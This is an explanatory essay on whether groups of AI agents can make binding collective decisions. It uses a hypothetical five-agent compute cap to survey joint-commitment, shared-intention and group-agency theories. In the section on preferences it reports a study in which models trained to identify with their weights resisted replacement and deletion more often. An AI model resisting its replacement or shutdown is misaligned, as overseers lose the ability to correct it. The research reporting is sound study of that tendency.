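# Can groups of AI agents make binding collective decisions?

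## What a binding collective decision is, and what AI agents may lack

A binding collective decision is one that a group makes by some procedure, such as a vote, and that still holds for its members even if they would now choose otherwise. Boards sign contracts and parliaments pass laws this way. Philosophers treat the subject as part of collective intentionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) defines as the power of minds to direct themselves jointly at objects, facts, goals or values. Most of that work is about groups of humans. AI agents now form groups too. These agents are language models that developers have given instructions, tools and sometimes stored memory so that they can act over several steps. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on the law of such agents, cites a commercial system that can direct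 up to 100 subordinate agents on a complex task. It is unclear whether such a group can bind itself, because its members may not last, have settled preferences or be able to commit themselves to anything.

In a hypothetical case, five AI agents share 100 units of computing time a day. On day one they vote, 3 to 2, to cap each agent at 20 units a day for a week. On day two each agent runs as a new instance with no memory of the vote. An instance is one run of an agent, with its own working context that lasts only as long as the run. One of the new instances has a job that needs 35 units, which would leave about 16 for each of the other four. What, if anything, makes the cap binding on that instance?

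Forgetting is only part of the problem. Two of the five agents voted against the cap, so from the first day it had to bind members who did not want it. The cap could also still be binding after the original voters are gone, as a company's contract is after the directors who signed it leave. Theories of group decisions disagree about what makes a decision binding on members who opposed it or had no part in it.

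### Three senses of "binding"

The cap might create a duty, have a legal effect or set a physical limit, and it could do any one of these without the others.

If the decision creates a duty, the instance that takes a 21st unit wrongs someone, presumably the other agents or the people whose work they do. Duties of this kind come with standing, the authority to demand that a member keep a commitment or to release the member from it. The other four could therefore object to the overuse or excuse it. Standing already matters in practice for AI agents. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), a study of simulated workplace chat, argues that the power to release an agent from a promise should depend on standing, not rank.

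The cap has legal effect if a court would uphold it, which requires a legal person to be involved. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own acts. A newborn has legal personhood but little legal agency, while a corporation has both. Ordinary law gives an AI agent neither, so a court would look for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. If the five principals had signed an agreement to honour their agents' votes, a court might hold them to the cap without needing to ask whether any agent recognised a duty.

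A physical limit is simpler because the system blocks the 21st unit. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a page of the manual for the coding agent Claude Code, describes project instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model receives the rules in these files as text and tends to follow them more consistently when the wording is specific. The surrounding program, by contrast, applies permission settings whatever the model decides. A 20-unit cap in the instruction file would therefore probably influence what the day-two instance does, while a cap built into the program that allocates computing time would prevent it from taking more. The second arrangement is a form of enforcement, which means anything that makes a decision hold against a member who resists it. But a limit doesn't show that anyone made a decision, because it could result from an administrator's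 typing error as well as from a vote.

### Converging, deciding and acting as a group

If the five agents had held no vote but all happened to use 20 units anyway, they would have converged on the same behaviour, which language models do rather easily. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports a test in which agents chose, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The group's loss was (*f* − *q*)², where *f* is the share of agents that took part and *q* is the target share. Each prompt also contained a random identifier that was irrelevant to the task. In all seven settings where the models reasoned before answering, their choices depended on that identifier. Under one rule in the paper, an agent takes part when its identifier is divisible by 1/*q*, which is 4 if the target share is a quarter. Agents that share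 such a rule can produce an orderly pattern without making a collective decision, and an agent that departs from the pattern breaks no agreement.

Shared opinion is not enough for a collective decision either. On what philosophers call the simple summative account, a group believes something if all or most of its members do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* presents an objection from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which every member of a philosophy department thinks eating meat is immoral but keeps quiet for fear of how others will respond. It is hard to call this the department's view, even though every member holds it. The example concerns people, but one can infer that five AI agents that each favour a 20-unit cap have not yet adopted one as a group.

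Adopting one requires a procedure, including an aggregation rule that turns the members' votes or judgments into one group result. The philosopher Christian List stresses in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that there is no fact about what a group thinks in aggregate until someone has settled the rule. Three votes out of five are enough to adopt the cap under simple majority but not under a two-thirds requirement. If each agent instead names the cap it would like, and the answers are 20, 20, 20, 40 and 50 units, the median rule gives 20 and the average gives 30. So a day-two instance would need the rule as well as the ballots to know what the group had decided. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) recommends social choice theory, the formal study of such rules, to people who build systems of AI agents.

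Besides making decisions, a group agent forms its own views of the world, has goals and acts on them. List distinguishes aggregate attitudes, which summarise what members think; common attitudes, which all members hold with a shared awareness that they do; and corporate attitudes, which belong to the group as an agent in its own right. Only a corporate attitude implies that there is a group agent. The 3–2 vote by itself yields an aggregate attitude. If the five agents also tracked how much computing time was left, aimed to keep every job running and revised the cap when demand fell, the case for calling them a group agent would be stronger, although List was writing about human groups. Binding decisions may not require a group agent. Two strangers who agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin have arguably bound themselves without becoming one.

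### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is built around a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights usually stay the same from one run to the next, and one set can serve many runs at once. Developers and users write instructions for the model, and tools such as a search function or a scheduler let it do more than produce text. The working context is the material available to the model in the current run. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, that includes the instructions, the files the agent has read and its own earlier responses. Some agents also have stored memory, usually text kept outside the model until software loads it into a later context. In the computing case, each ballot existed in a day-one context. Unless something copied the ballot into storage, the day-two instance has no record of the vote, even though it has the same weights as the voter.

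This construction allows things that do not happen to human committee members.

- **Copying.** Arbel and colleagues note that whoever copies an agent may take the weights alone, the weights with the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Copy both dissenters just before the ballot and a 3–2 victory for the cap becomes a 3–4 defeat.
- **Restarting.** A restart discards the working context, as happens overnight in the example.
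- **Editing.** Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, lists five layers at which a long-running agent can change: pretraining, later alignment training, the agent's account of itself, its memory and further adjustment of the weights. Tallam argues that governing the agent becomes harder when changes come fast, are hard to reverse and are hard to observe. Deleting one line from a memory file could remove the vote.
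- **Merging.** An operator can feed the notes of two agents to a single successor. It is not obvious whether that successor may use 20 units or 40.

It is also unclear which of these parts is the member that voted. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, list five things that a model's "I" might refer to: its weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. Each lasts and ends under different conditions. If the member is the running instance, none of the voters still existed on day two. If it is the weights, and all five agents run on the same model, the voter still exists, but the five agents were only ever one voter. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for another candidate, a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversation and its memory. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favors the model as it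 runs on a single conversation. Neither proposal concerns voting, but under both, a day-two instance that inherits no conversation would seem to be a new member.

### Three suspected lacks

People who doubt that AI agents can bind themselves may have different defects in mind, and each defect has a weak and a strong form.

| What may be missing | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Members that last | A new instance has no memory of earlier ones by default, but builders can supply a record. | An AI agent cannot have any memory of its own: an instance that reads the record learns what some other agent did. |
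| Stable preferences | Rankings of options shift with wording, repetition or company unless builders take steps to steady them. | No ranking lies behind the answers, so a vote has nothing to express. |
| Ability to commit | In many set-ups an agent cannot secure a future action, because it will not run again or lacks the right tool. | An AI agent cannot owe anyone an action, whatever tools it has. |

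The weak forms describe how developers currently build agents, so they can go out of date. *Agentifying Agentic AI* observed in 2025 that most such systems treated each interaction as stateless, with no lasting record of past behaviour. By mid-2026, Claude Code saved automatic notes by default in a folder shared by sessions working on the same project. These notes would help the day-two instances only partly, because the model selects what to record and might leave out the vote, and each session loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes.

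The strong form of the objection about memory concerns identity, so longer notes would not answer it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), an essay on the recognisable character of AI systems, points out that a fresh conversation can show the same character immediately without any of the earlier conversation's history. The day-two instance may well reason and write exactly like the agent that voted, but that does not settle whether the vote counts as its own.

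For preferences, the weak form follows fairly directly from how agents get their goals. Arbel and colleagues trace those goals to the training data, two kinds of reward-based training, the developer's instructions, the user's request and the surrounding environment. The last three can change overnight while the weights stay the same, so a repeat of the ballot might go 1–4. Some change in preferences is compatible with binding decisions, which people make partly because they expect to change their minds. Arbel and colleagues worry about radical instability, because something whose goals, beliefs and memories change all the time will not act rationally to bring anything about.

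Hao and Ho's experiment gives some reason to doubt the strong form. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, after filtering out every statement of preference or intention. Models that learned to identify with their weights then rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often, on average, than models without this training. These choices were made in written scenarios, so they may not predict how the models would act in practice. But they suggest a tendency that is regular enough to measure and that an operator can shift with a modest amount of training.

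For the ability to commit, there is a definition precise enough to apply to the cap. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, study assistants that make promises such as "I'll remind you tomorrow". They write a commitment as

*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, *φ*, *α*, *ρ*, *δ*⟩

where the debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the period *δ*, unless *ρ* releases the debtor. Their own cases all have a user as creditor. Carried over to the vote by inference, *x* is one agent, *y* the other four, *α* staying at or below 20 units, *φ* the start of a new day, *δ* the week and *ρ* a vote to repeal.

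Tang and colleagues call a promise about the future empty if nothing in the agent's set-up could carry it out when the time comes. That depends on the agent's tools and on whether it can act after its turn, schedule actions, keep memory across sessions and place obligations on third parties. This is the weak form of the lack, which a builder could fix by adding a scheduler or a memory. Their condition that an agent cannot directly commit another agent, which follows earlier work on commitments between software agents, is a bigger problem for the cap. If the day-two instance is a different agent from the one that voted, then *x* no longer exists and had no power to bind its successor. In that case, a strong lack of lasting members would also cause a failure of commitment, even for agents that could commit themselves for an afternoon.

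An agent's statements are not enough to show that it has a commitment. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's description of itself, the goals and plans that constrain its behaviour, and the underlying memory slots and tool permissions. A day-two instance might say that it always keeps to 20 units even though neither its plan nor its permissions contain that limit.

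### Four views

Four views give different answers about the day-two instances.

- **Every member must be able to commit.** A group binds itself only through ties that its members take on, such as Gilbert's joint commitment, which people make together and none of them can cancel alone.
- **Organisation can make a group an agent.** With suitable roles, rules and records, the group itself can hold a decision while its members come and go.
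- **Law or code does the binding.** A legal rule or a program makes the decision hold, whatever the members are like inside.
- **Only the people behind the agents are bound.** Rights and duties fall on human beings and their organisations, so a vote among AI agents can bind their principals at most.

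## The view that every member must be able to commit

The main reason for thinking that a group can bind itself only if its members can commit themselves is that a group can act only through its members. When a board decides to sell a factory, somebody has to treat the sale as settled and draw up the papers. If nobody on the board or its staff could treat anything as settled, the decision would make no difference.

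People who hold this view can accept that a program could keep the five agents to 20 units without the agents committing to anything. But on their view, the vote itself binds the agents only if it matters even to an agent that would now rather use 35 units, and something about that agent must explain why.

Margaret Gilbert thinks the explanation is an obligation to the other members. Michael Bratman explains it by plans that fit together, and David Velleman by statements that the speakers then want to make true. All three wrote about people, so what follows about AI agents is inference except where a source deals with AI. In computing, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) defined joint commitment for a team in *On Acting Together*, using a formal logic of belief, action and time. They held that simultaneous, coordinated actions are not enough to make a team, because its members must also know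 and care how the whole effort is going.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) starts with Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he keep going and to rebuke him for stopping. A bystander is not obviously in that position. Gilbert calls this a difference in standing, and she treats "Marta has the standing to demand that José walk on" as equivalent to "José owes it to Marta to walk on". If José announces that he is going home, Marta may also feel that he should have got her agreement first.

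Gilbert thinks all this can hold even if neither of them wants to reach the bank. Marta may be planning to start a quarrel halfway there, and José may be planning to complain about his knee. So the obligation can't come from their private goals. Gilbert thinks it comes from a joint commitment.

1. Each person openly expresses readiness for the commitment to be in place.
2. These expressions become common knowledge: everyone knows about them, knows that the others know, and so on. The commitment now exists, and nobody has to do anything further.
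3. The parties ought, as one, to do what they are committed to, other things being equal. Contrary wishes are not enough to tip the balance. Each person is also individually committed to playing a part, and these individual commitments stand or fall together.
4. Nobody can cancel the commitment alone. Unless the parties had some other understanding from the start, all of them must take part in ending it.
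5. Each party has standing to demand that the others conform.

The last step needs an argument, since people can be bound to do something without owing it to anyone. Gilbert borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's suggestion that to demand an action with standing is to demand it as in some sense one's own. Because Marta helped make the commitment that settled what she and José ought to do, she has the standing to demand that he keep it, which the bystander lacks.

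A vote fits what Gilbert calls the non-basic case, in which people openly express readiness to be committed, within certain limits, by whatever some process produces, such as the decisions of one member. If all five agents had accepted majority voting on computing time in this way, the cap would bind even the two that voted against it, just as Marta is bound despite her private wish to turn back. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, counts this as an advantage of the theory, because people do commit to joint plans that they dislike and even hope will fail.

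The theory lets members out of a commitment in some cases. In another of Gilbert's examples, Patty and Fred start walking together on the understanding that they will continue only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop when she likes. People who become unable to go on usually say so, and the others accept it. The day-two instance with the 35-unit job could not use that excuse, because it is able to stop at 20 and leave the job unfinished.

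On Gilbert's account, these obligations are not moral ones. Two burglars can owe it to each other to do their parts in a burglary, even though doing so would be morally wrong. This may make the theory easier to extend to AI agents, because it does not require that members have a moral sense or that they can be morally wronged.

### Bratman's shared intention

A central question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* is whether the ideas that explain one person's action are enough to explain people acting together. Gilbert thinks they are not, while Bratman tries to show that they can be, starting from individuals' plans.

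In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman uses the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan gives him a reason to look for an airline ticket and rules out a trip to Paris, but it leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. It also puts him under rational pressure to find the means in time, keep his plans consistent with one another, and not reopen the question without new information. The last of these, a pressure towards stability, lets a decision made today organise what he does in a month.

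*Acting with AI* (2026) applies this theory directly to legal liability for AI agents, whereas the philosophers' ideas can usually be applied to AI only by inference. The paper stresses that intentions must last long enough to coordinate later behaviour, though new information may change them. An agent that lost its plans every night would have trouble meeting that condition even when acting alone.

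Bratman builds a shared intention from individual plans of this kind. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston together if five conditions hold:

- Each intends that they travel there together.
- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that their more detailed plans will mesh and that they will respond to each other along the way.
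- Each intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

The fourth condition can hold because the trip would be no fun alone, because one traveller needs help with boarding, or because the two have exchanged promises. Something similar could hold among the five agents if each saw that keeping to 20 units was pointless once the others stopped doing so.

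Promises are only one of those reasons, so Bratman does not think a shared intention has to involve obligations. A cellist can keep time with a violist because both intend to play the quartet by meshing their parts. Two admirers of the individualist writer Ayn Rand could sing together even after each had said "no obligations". Bratman (2008) relays a comparison between this kind of arrangement and "employment at will" in American law.

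Smith points out that any party can end a shared intention of Bratman's kind by dropping their own part of it, whereas parties to a joint commitment can end it only by agreement or by fulfilling it. Under Gilbert's theory, the instance with the 35-unit job needs the consent of the other four before it exceeds the cap. Under Bratman's, it faces only rational pressure not to change its plans without new information, and the job is new information because it arrived overnight.

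The two theories also differ in what they can rule out. Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency" because he describes conditions that are enough for acting together and leaves open whether other conditions would also be enough. A group of AI agents that failed all five of his conditions might therefore still be able to act together. Gilbert, by contrast, says that people act together if and only if they act in light of a joint commitment. So the claim that every member *must* be able to commit rests mainly on Gilbert.

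### Designing creatures that can act together

Gilbert replied to Bratman with a story that presents their disagreement as a design problem. A buyer called the Decider, or Dee, wants human-like creatures that can carry a heavy table up to her house, play string quartets and play nicely together in their free time. Two firms bid to supply them.

The Bratman firm offers creatures that plan individually. Each creature keeps its intention only as long as the others keep theirs, but it still controls what it intends. Dee worries that a creature drawn to something else halfway up the steps can change its mind and put down its end of the table. The firm offers to add a moral sense, but it can't guarantee the result, because a creature might adopt Ayn Rand's morality and conclude that it may quit whenever it likes.

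The Gilbert firm sells creatures that understand joint commitments and can make them. They know that a joint commitment should override their own inclinations, that none of them can cancel it alone, and that each owes the others its part. Dee wonders whether they will live in fear of being told off. The firm assures her that they need not rebuke one another and will often do better to help a creature that is falling behind, and she signs with the firm.

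In her story, Gilbert asks what a builder would have to put into an agent. Developers of AI agents actually face this question, although she was not writing about them. She answers that interdependent intentions are not enough. A creature without joint commitment can stop taking part, and the others would have no complaint against it except any that its moral sense happened to supply.

But Dee mainly wants efficiency, and a joint commitment is not the only way to get it. She could order creatures that are incapable of quitting, and they would deliver the table even more reliably than Gilbert's creatures, which can break a commitment and sometimes have good reason to. A developer might train an AI agent never to abandon a shared task, which would make it dependable without giving anyone standing to demand its help. So the story supports the claim that joint commitment adds something to planning,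 but it is weaker evidence that a reliable group needs it.

Bratman doubts that joint commitment alone would move the table. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), he returns to the case in which Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank but each secretly intends to stop. On Gilbert's account they have a joint commitment, but their actual intentions would explain why the walk broke down rather than why it happened. Gilbert answers that a collective goal gives each party a reason to pursue it even without a matching personal goal. That answer works only for members that respond to such reasons, so the Gilbert firm would have to build in this responsiveness along with the commitment.

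In the story, the creatures' owner decides which joint commitments they will make, except when she leaves them free to devise their own amusements. Gilbert evidently sees no conflict between the creatures having an owner and their owing something to one another. If that is right, the five agents could be committed to one another even though each works for a principal. Having principals would complicate the question of who can release them, because the principals might be able to call off the arrangement even though no single agent could.

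### Velleman on sharing an intention

Intentions are hard to share because forming one settles what will be done. If one person decides that two people will lift a sofa, the other seems to have nothing left to decide. If each decides only about one end of the sofa, neither has settled whether they will lift it. Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, solves the problem with an exchange in which one person says, "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers, "Then I will."

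Velleman borrows the philosopher John Searle's idea that an intention is a representation that causes behaviour by representing itself as causing it. That definition allows the representation to be outside anyone's head. Someone in an armchair who says "I'm going out for a walk" may get up partly because staying put would make the statement false. In that case, Velleman argues, the spoken words are themselves the intention. In the exchange between two people, each statement can cause behaviour in this way only in combination with the other, so it takes both statements to settle what the two people will do.

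The proposal is attractive for AI agents because it locates the intention in public words. Velleman allows for written intentions as well as spoken ones, and agents routinely produce and store text. Suppose one agent posts "I'll stay under 20 units if the rest of you will", and the other four reply "Then I will." By extension from Velleman's case, the thread would contain a single intention belonging to all five, and one could conclude this without first settling what goes on inside the models.

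The thread alone isn't enough to keep a joint decision in force, however. Velleman says each party must remember what they said, have some motive to make it true, and have an idea of how much time is left. He adds that saying "I promise" creates a promise even when the speaker is insincere, because social convention makes it one, whereas saying "I intend" creates an intention only if saying it has some tendency to produce the action. So if the day-two instances read the thread and it has no effect on what they do, the thread merely records an intention that has lapsed. Tests of promise-keeping can measure whether models act on such statements.

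Another difficulty is how the exchange starts. Stephen Butterfill's lecture *Joint Action* presents the philosopher Abraham Roth's objection that if Bob is committed on condition that Sue is, and Sue on condition that Bob is, then Bob's commitment depends on itself, and it is unclear that he has one at all. Velleman answers that "I will if you will" is already a real, though conditional, act of willing, and that "Then I will" meets its condition. This seems to work when people speak in turn, but it is less clear what happens if five agents all post "I will if you will" at once. Velleman himself says that answering one conditional with another does not satisfactorily conclude the exchange. Rachar's *Conditional intentions and shared agency* defends a newer account that also builds collective intentions from individual conditional ones.

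### Bratman on institutions

Smith notes that Bratman's earlier book on shared intention set aside unequal authority, legal institutions and turnover of agents, so it does not cover the five computing agents, a group whose membership changes every night. Bratman took up larger and longer-lived groups in *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022), and his account there changes what the group needs from each member.

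Bratman builds on an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that a social rule exists when people regularly behave in some way and treat that behaviour as a standard for criticising themselves and others. Bratman explains the second part as a shared policy of conforming. Some social rules are procedures for resolving problems, such as a rule that a majority vote sets the budget. According to Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, Bratman holds that an institution counts as intending an action if such a procedure favours it. The abstract of Bratman's *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* adds that the members need not have a corresponding shared intention. Some may not even know what the institution intends.

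Not everybody has to share the policy behind the procedure either. Roth (2023), reviewing the book, says that Bratman divides the people under a rule into a kernel, who share the policy, and a penumbra, who do not but may still have reasons to go along with it. So although this theory began with the plans of individuals, it ends up requiring only the kernel, not every member, to be able to commit. Philip Pettit, who is closer to the view that organisation can make a group an agent, requires members' acquiescence.

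An institution also survives the replacement of its members if later people hold similar rules for reasons that trace back to the earlier ones. But according to Roth, the special relation between people who share an intention does not carry over to new people, so a later generation may be coping with the institution it inherits rather than participating in it. The day-two instances would be in that position. The cap could be the group's intention, and an instance could have practical reasons to respect it, perhaps because the others would retaliate, but that would not make the instance a party to any shared plan that contains the cap.

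Brown objects on different grounds, arguing that Bratman cannot explain what evidence an institution has or why it acts as it does. If an institution had whatever evidence any of its members has, a university department would have evidence of sexual harassment that only the harasser and the victim knew about. Its evidence would also contradict itself if two members justifiably believed opposite things. Bratman accepts that a company can intend to send medical supplies abroad without any reason of its own, because its members back the plan for different reasons. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, another discussion of the book, suggests that a morally accountable agent would avoid acting for no reason.

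These gaps would matter in the computing case as soon as conditions changed. If one agent found that demand had fallen and nobody needed the cap any more, it would be unclear whether the group had that information. If the group had adopted the cap for no particular reason, a later instance would struggle to tell which new facts should lead the group to reconsider it.

### What the theories require of a member

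The theories have rather different requirements. Those in the table are reconstructions, since none of these philosophers wrote requirements for AI agents.

| Theory | Memory | Preferences | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's joint commitment | Enough to know that it is a party, if the commitment is to affect what it does | No particular ones; it may oppose the goal | It can openly express readiness and understands that it cannot cancel alone |
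| Bratman's shared intention | It keeps the plan, and some idea of the others' plans, until the action | Its reasons may differ from the others', but its intention must be fairly stable | It can intend that the group act and adjust its own plans to fit; it need not owe the others anything |
| Velleman's shared intention | It remembers what the parties said and how long they have | Some motive to make its words true | It can make a conditional statement that tends to bring about the action |
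| Bratman's institution | Kernel members retain the procedure; others may know little | Kernel members hold a steady policy; others may be indifferent | Kernel members share the policy; others only need reasons to conform |

The theories demand the least in the preferences column and more in the memory column. None of them requires the five agents to agree about how much computing time each should have, or to keep liking the cap after they adopt it.

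If nobody stored the vote, then on Bratman's account the shared intention ended when the agents' day-one contexts did, because no agent still has the plan. It also ended on Velleman's account, because no agent remembers what any of them said. An institution of the kind Bratman describes would survive only if a kernel, meaning a core group of agents, still held the voting rule. All five agents restarted overnight, so no such group remains.

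Gilbert's theory gives a less obvious answer, which depends on a theory of personal identity. Smith interprets a joint commitment as being like having promised something. On this reading, it consists of a past act and the fact that nobody has since fulfilled or rescinded the commitment, and it affects behaviour only through people's beliefs and memories about it. A person who forgets a promise has still made it. If the day-two instance is the same agent as the day-one voter, it may therefore have an obligation that it doesn't know about, to four others that have also forgotten it. If it is a new agent, it never expressed readiness for anything and owes nothing.

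If each instance reads a full record of the vote when it starts, this could satisfy the memory requirement in all four theories, provided that reading a record counts as remembering. A builder could also have every instance post a message each morning accepting the votes of earlier instances. Gilbert's theory requires a new party to express readiness openly, and this message seems to meet that requirement, at least if a model's message can express readiness. But she describes the process as broadly psychological, so a sceptic could reply that the message expresses nothing.

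Even without that worry, if the new instance is free to withhold the morning message, it is bound only by its own acceptance, not by yesterday's vote. The instance with the 35-unit job has a clear motive to refuse. If the builder's program posts the message automatically, the instance cannot refuse, but then it is hard to see the message as expressing the instance's readiness. A group that replaces all its members every night could therefore satisfy Gilbert's conditions each morning and still never make a decision that lasts until the next day, unless the successors count as the original parties. Human groups face a milder version of this problem when members leave, but they rarely lose everyone at once.

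### Has Gilbert explained the obligations?

Much of this depends on Gilbert being right that joint commitments exist and carry obligations. In his slides for *Are There Joint Commitments?*, Butterfill doubts that she has shown this. He argues that people can express readiness to commit without committing, just as they can express readiness to lift a table without lifting it. He also considers an exchange in which Jessica asks, "Shall we meet at six?" and Joe says, "Sure." They may have made a joint commitment, or each may only have made a separate commitment to the other.

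Smith offers a partial reply. Philosophers explain the state of having promised by saying what brings it about, and no one complains that they haven't said what it is made of. Gilbert can explain joint commitment the same way, by pointing to agreements, which are hardly mysterious. This seems fair, but it leaves Butterfill's second doubt in place, since an agreement might equally well produce two separate commitments. The difference would matter for the cap. If each of the five agents had a separate commitment to each of the others, any one of them could presumably waive the duty another owed it, and there would be no single commitment that all five had to rescind together.

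Bratman's version of the complaint is that obligations need support from a norm that somebody has defended. His hard cases are shared activities that are trivial or immoral, or that one party joined because of coercion or deception. When people who act together do owe each other something, he thinks familiar moral considerations can often explain why, such as the assurances they gave or the reliance they deliberately encouraged. Gilbert would answer that this explains a different kind of obligation. The obligations she means concern who has standing to demand what, and the parties have that standing because they made the commitment together, whether or not it is morally acceptable.

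The dispute affects how much an AI agent would need to be bound. If obligations come from assurance and reliance, somebody must have relied on the agent in a way that matters morally, and the obvious candidates are the people whose jobs depend on a fair share of computing time. If obligations come from co-authorship, the other agents would be enough to bind it. Co-authorship explains why Marta, unlike a bystander, can complain. It explains less persuasively why anyone should care about her complaint, and a defender of Gilbert would have to say more about that before building that account into a machine.

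### What people think about joint commitment

Gilbert bases her theory partly on informal observation of how people understand acting together. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, checked some of her examples in three preregistered survey experiments with people recruited online. In the first, 92 participants read one of three stories about Ned and Olive on a hill. In each story Olive tells a passer-by, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants then rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the statement was accurate and that the two had a commitment to reach the top. The average ratings were:

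| Story | The statement is accurate | They have a commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Ned and Olive have a joint plan and are following it | 4.56 | 4.08 |
| They have a joint plan, but each has secretly decided to stop halfway | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| They never had a joint plan | 2.86 | 2.89 |

If neither person can cancel a joint commitment alone, the first two stories should get similar ratings, both higher than the third. Instead, when the people in the story secretly changed their minds, ratings fell to about the same level as when there was no joint plan. Answers to a third question, about obligation, did not differ significantly between the stories. The second experiment, with 91 participants, used the plainer words "We will walk to the top of the hill" and found much the same pattern.

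The third experiment, with 63 participants, used a five-set tennis match, which neither player could finish alone. Secret decisions to stop after the second set again lowered the ratings for commitment, from 3.70 to 2.83. But they did not significantly lower agreement that the players were "playing a 5-set match", a result that fits Gilbert's view better.

These results are a bigger problem for Gilbert than they would be for most philosophers, because she holds that people who share an intention understand the obligations that come with it. She could drop that claim. Michael and Butterfill also mention replies that preserve more of her theory. People may connect these ideas without being able to say so in a survey. And in the altered stories both parties had changed their minds, so it could still be true that one person cannot cancel a commitment while the other keeps to it. That is the situation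 in the computing case, where one instance wants 35 units and the others may be content with 20. The stories also involve casual outings with no vote or agreed procedure, so they provide little evidence about whether people think a formal decision binds a dissenter.

Michael and Butterfill report that in an earlier study by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar, participants thought that someone who drops out of a joint activity is obliged to notify the partner but not to ask permission. Guido Löhr objected that the questions differed in wording, since one asked what people "should" do and the other what they "have to" do. If the finding survives that objection and carries over to AI agents, the instance with the 35-unit job would be obliged to warn the other four before going over the cap, but would not need their consent.

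## The view that organisation can make a group an agent

A company's contract can outlast the directors who signed it. The obvious explanation is that the company made the promise and the directors only acted for it. People who think organisation can make a group an agent take this explanation more or less literally. It would help with the overnight restart, which is a problem for Gilbert, Bratman and Velleman because they mostly look for the commitment in the members. If the group itself can be committed to the 20-unit cap, it may not matter that none of the voters still exists.

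For this to work, the group needs views and goals of its own, which can differ from those of its current members. The case for such views rests partly on a general account of agents and partly on a problem with voting.

### Corporations as a model for AI

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the part of beliefs.
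- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the part of goals.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

In List's example, an agent believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. A firm that forecasts demand, aims for a profit and changes its prices fits the same pattern. Many groups do not, and List thinks that when workers go on strike or villagers provide something for the whole village, the individuals are still the ones acting. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), an interview about swarms of AI agents, he also says that a crowd flowing through a public space may have emergent properties, but that these do not make it an agent.

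On this account, corporations and AI systems are alike because both can be agents without being individual humans. List suggests that a corporation is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social rather than electronic hardware. This reflects the functionalist idea that agency depends on how something works, whatever it is made of. A group of AI agents would presumably combine both kinds of hardware, since its members run on computers while rules and roles connect them. List wrote in 2021 that researchers on multi-agent systems had studied how agents interact more than whether the whole system becomes an agent.

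List argues that talk of what a company wants is more than a figure of speech, because social scientists can't do without it. Economists treat firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a game between two states. If a good theory has to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. By this standard, the five computing agents are a group agent only if treating them as one agent explains something that treating them as five separate agents would not.

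In the interview, Matija Franklin of Google DeepMind asked whether recent multi-agent systems show early signs of group agency. In his reply, List discussed the pooling of judgments, which he described as a separate interest. In the 1990s his colleague Nicholas Miller used multiple-choice exams from the University of Maryland to score a hypothetical student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This student did much better on average than the real students, but it is hardly an agent under List's three conditions, because it had no goals and never did anything. A team of AI agents that outperforms all of its members may likewise be pooling their answers well without being an agent.

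List calls corporations a template for thinking about AI, though he does not claim that everything carries over. He focuses largely on who should answer for harm when no individual is fully responsible. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, disputes List's regulatory conclusions.

### The discursive dilemma

A group can end up with views that its members do not share even when only three of them vote. Suppose that three agents have agreed to cap computing time if and only if time is scarce (*p*) and a cap would help (*q*). They vote as follows:

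| | Is time scarce? (*p*) | Would a cap help? (*q*) | Adopt the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent. Agent B, for instance, thinks that a cap would not help, so it votes against one. The majority, however, accepts both conditions for a cap and rejects the cap. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, calls this problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question, or it can make sure that its views are consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both. (The votes concern what is true or required, so this is a different problem from the cycles that can arise when members rank options by preference.)

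The contradiction makes it unclear what the vote binds the agents to do. An agent that wants extra time can cite the 2–1 majority against the cap. Another can cite the majority votes on *p* and *q* and the rule that all three agents accepted beforehand.

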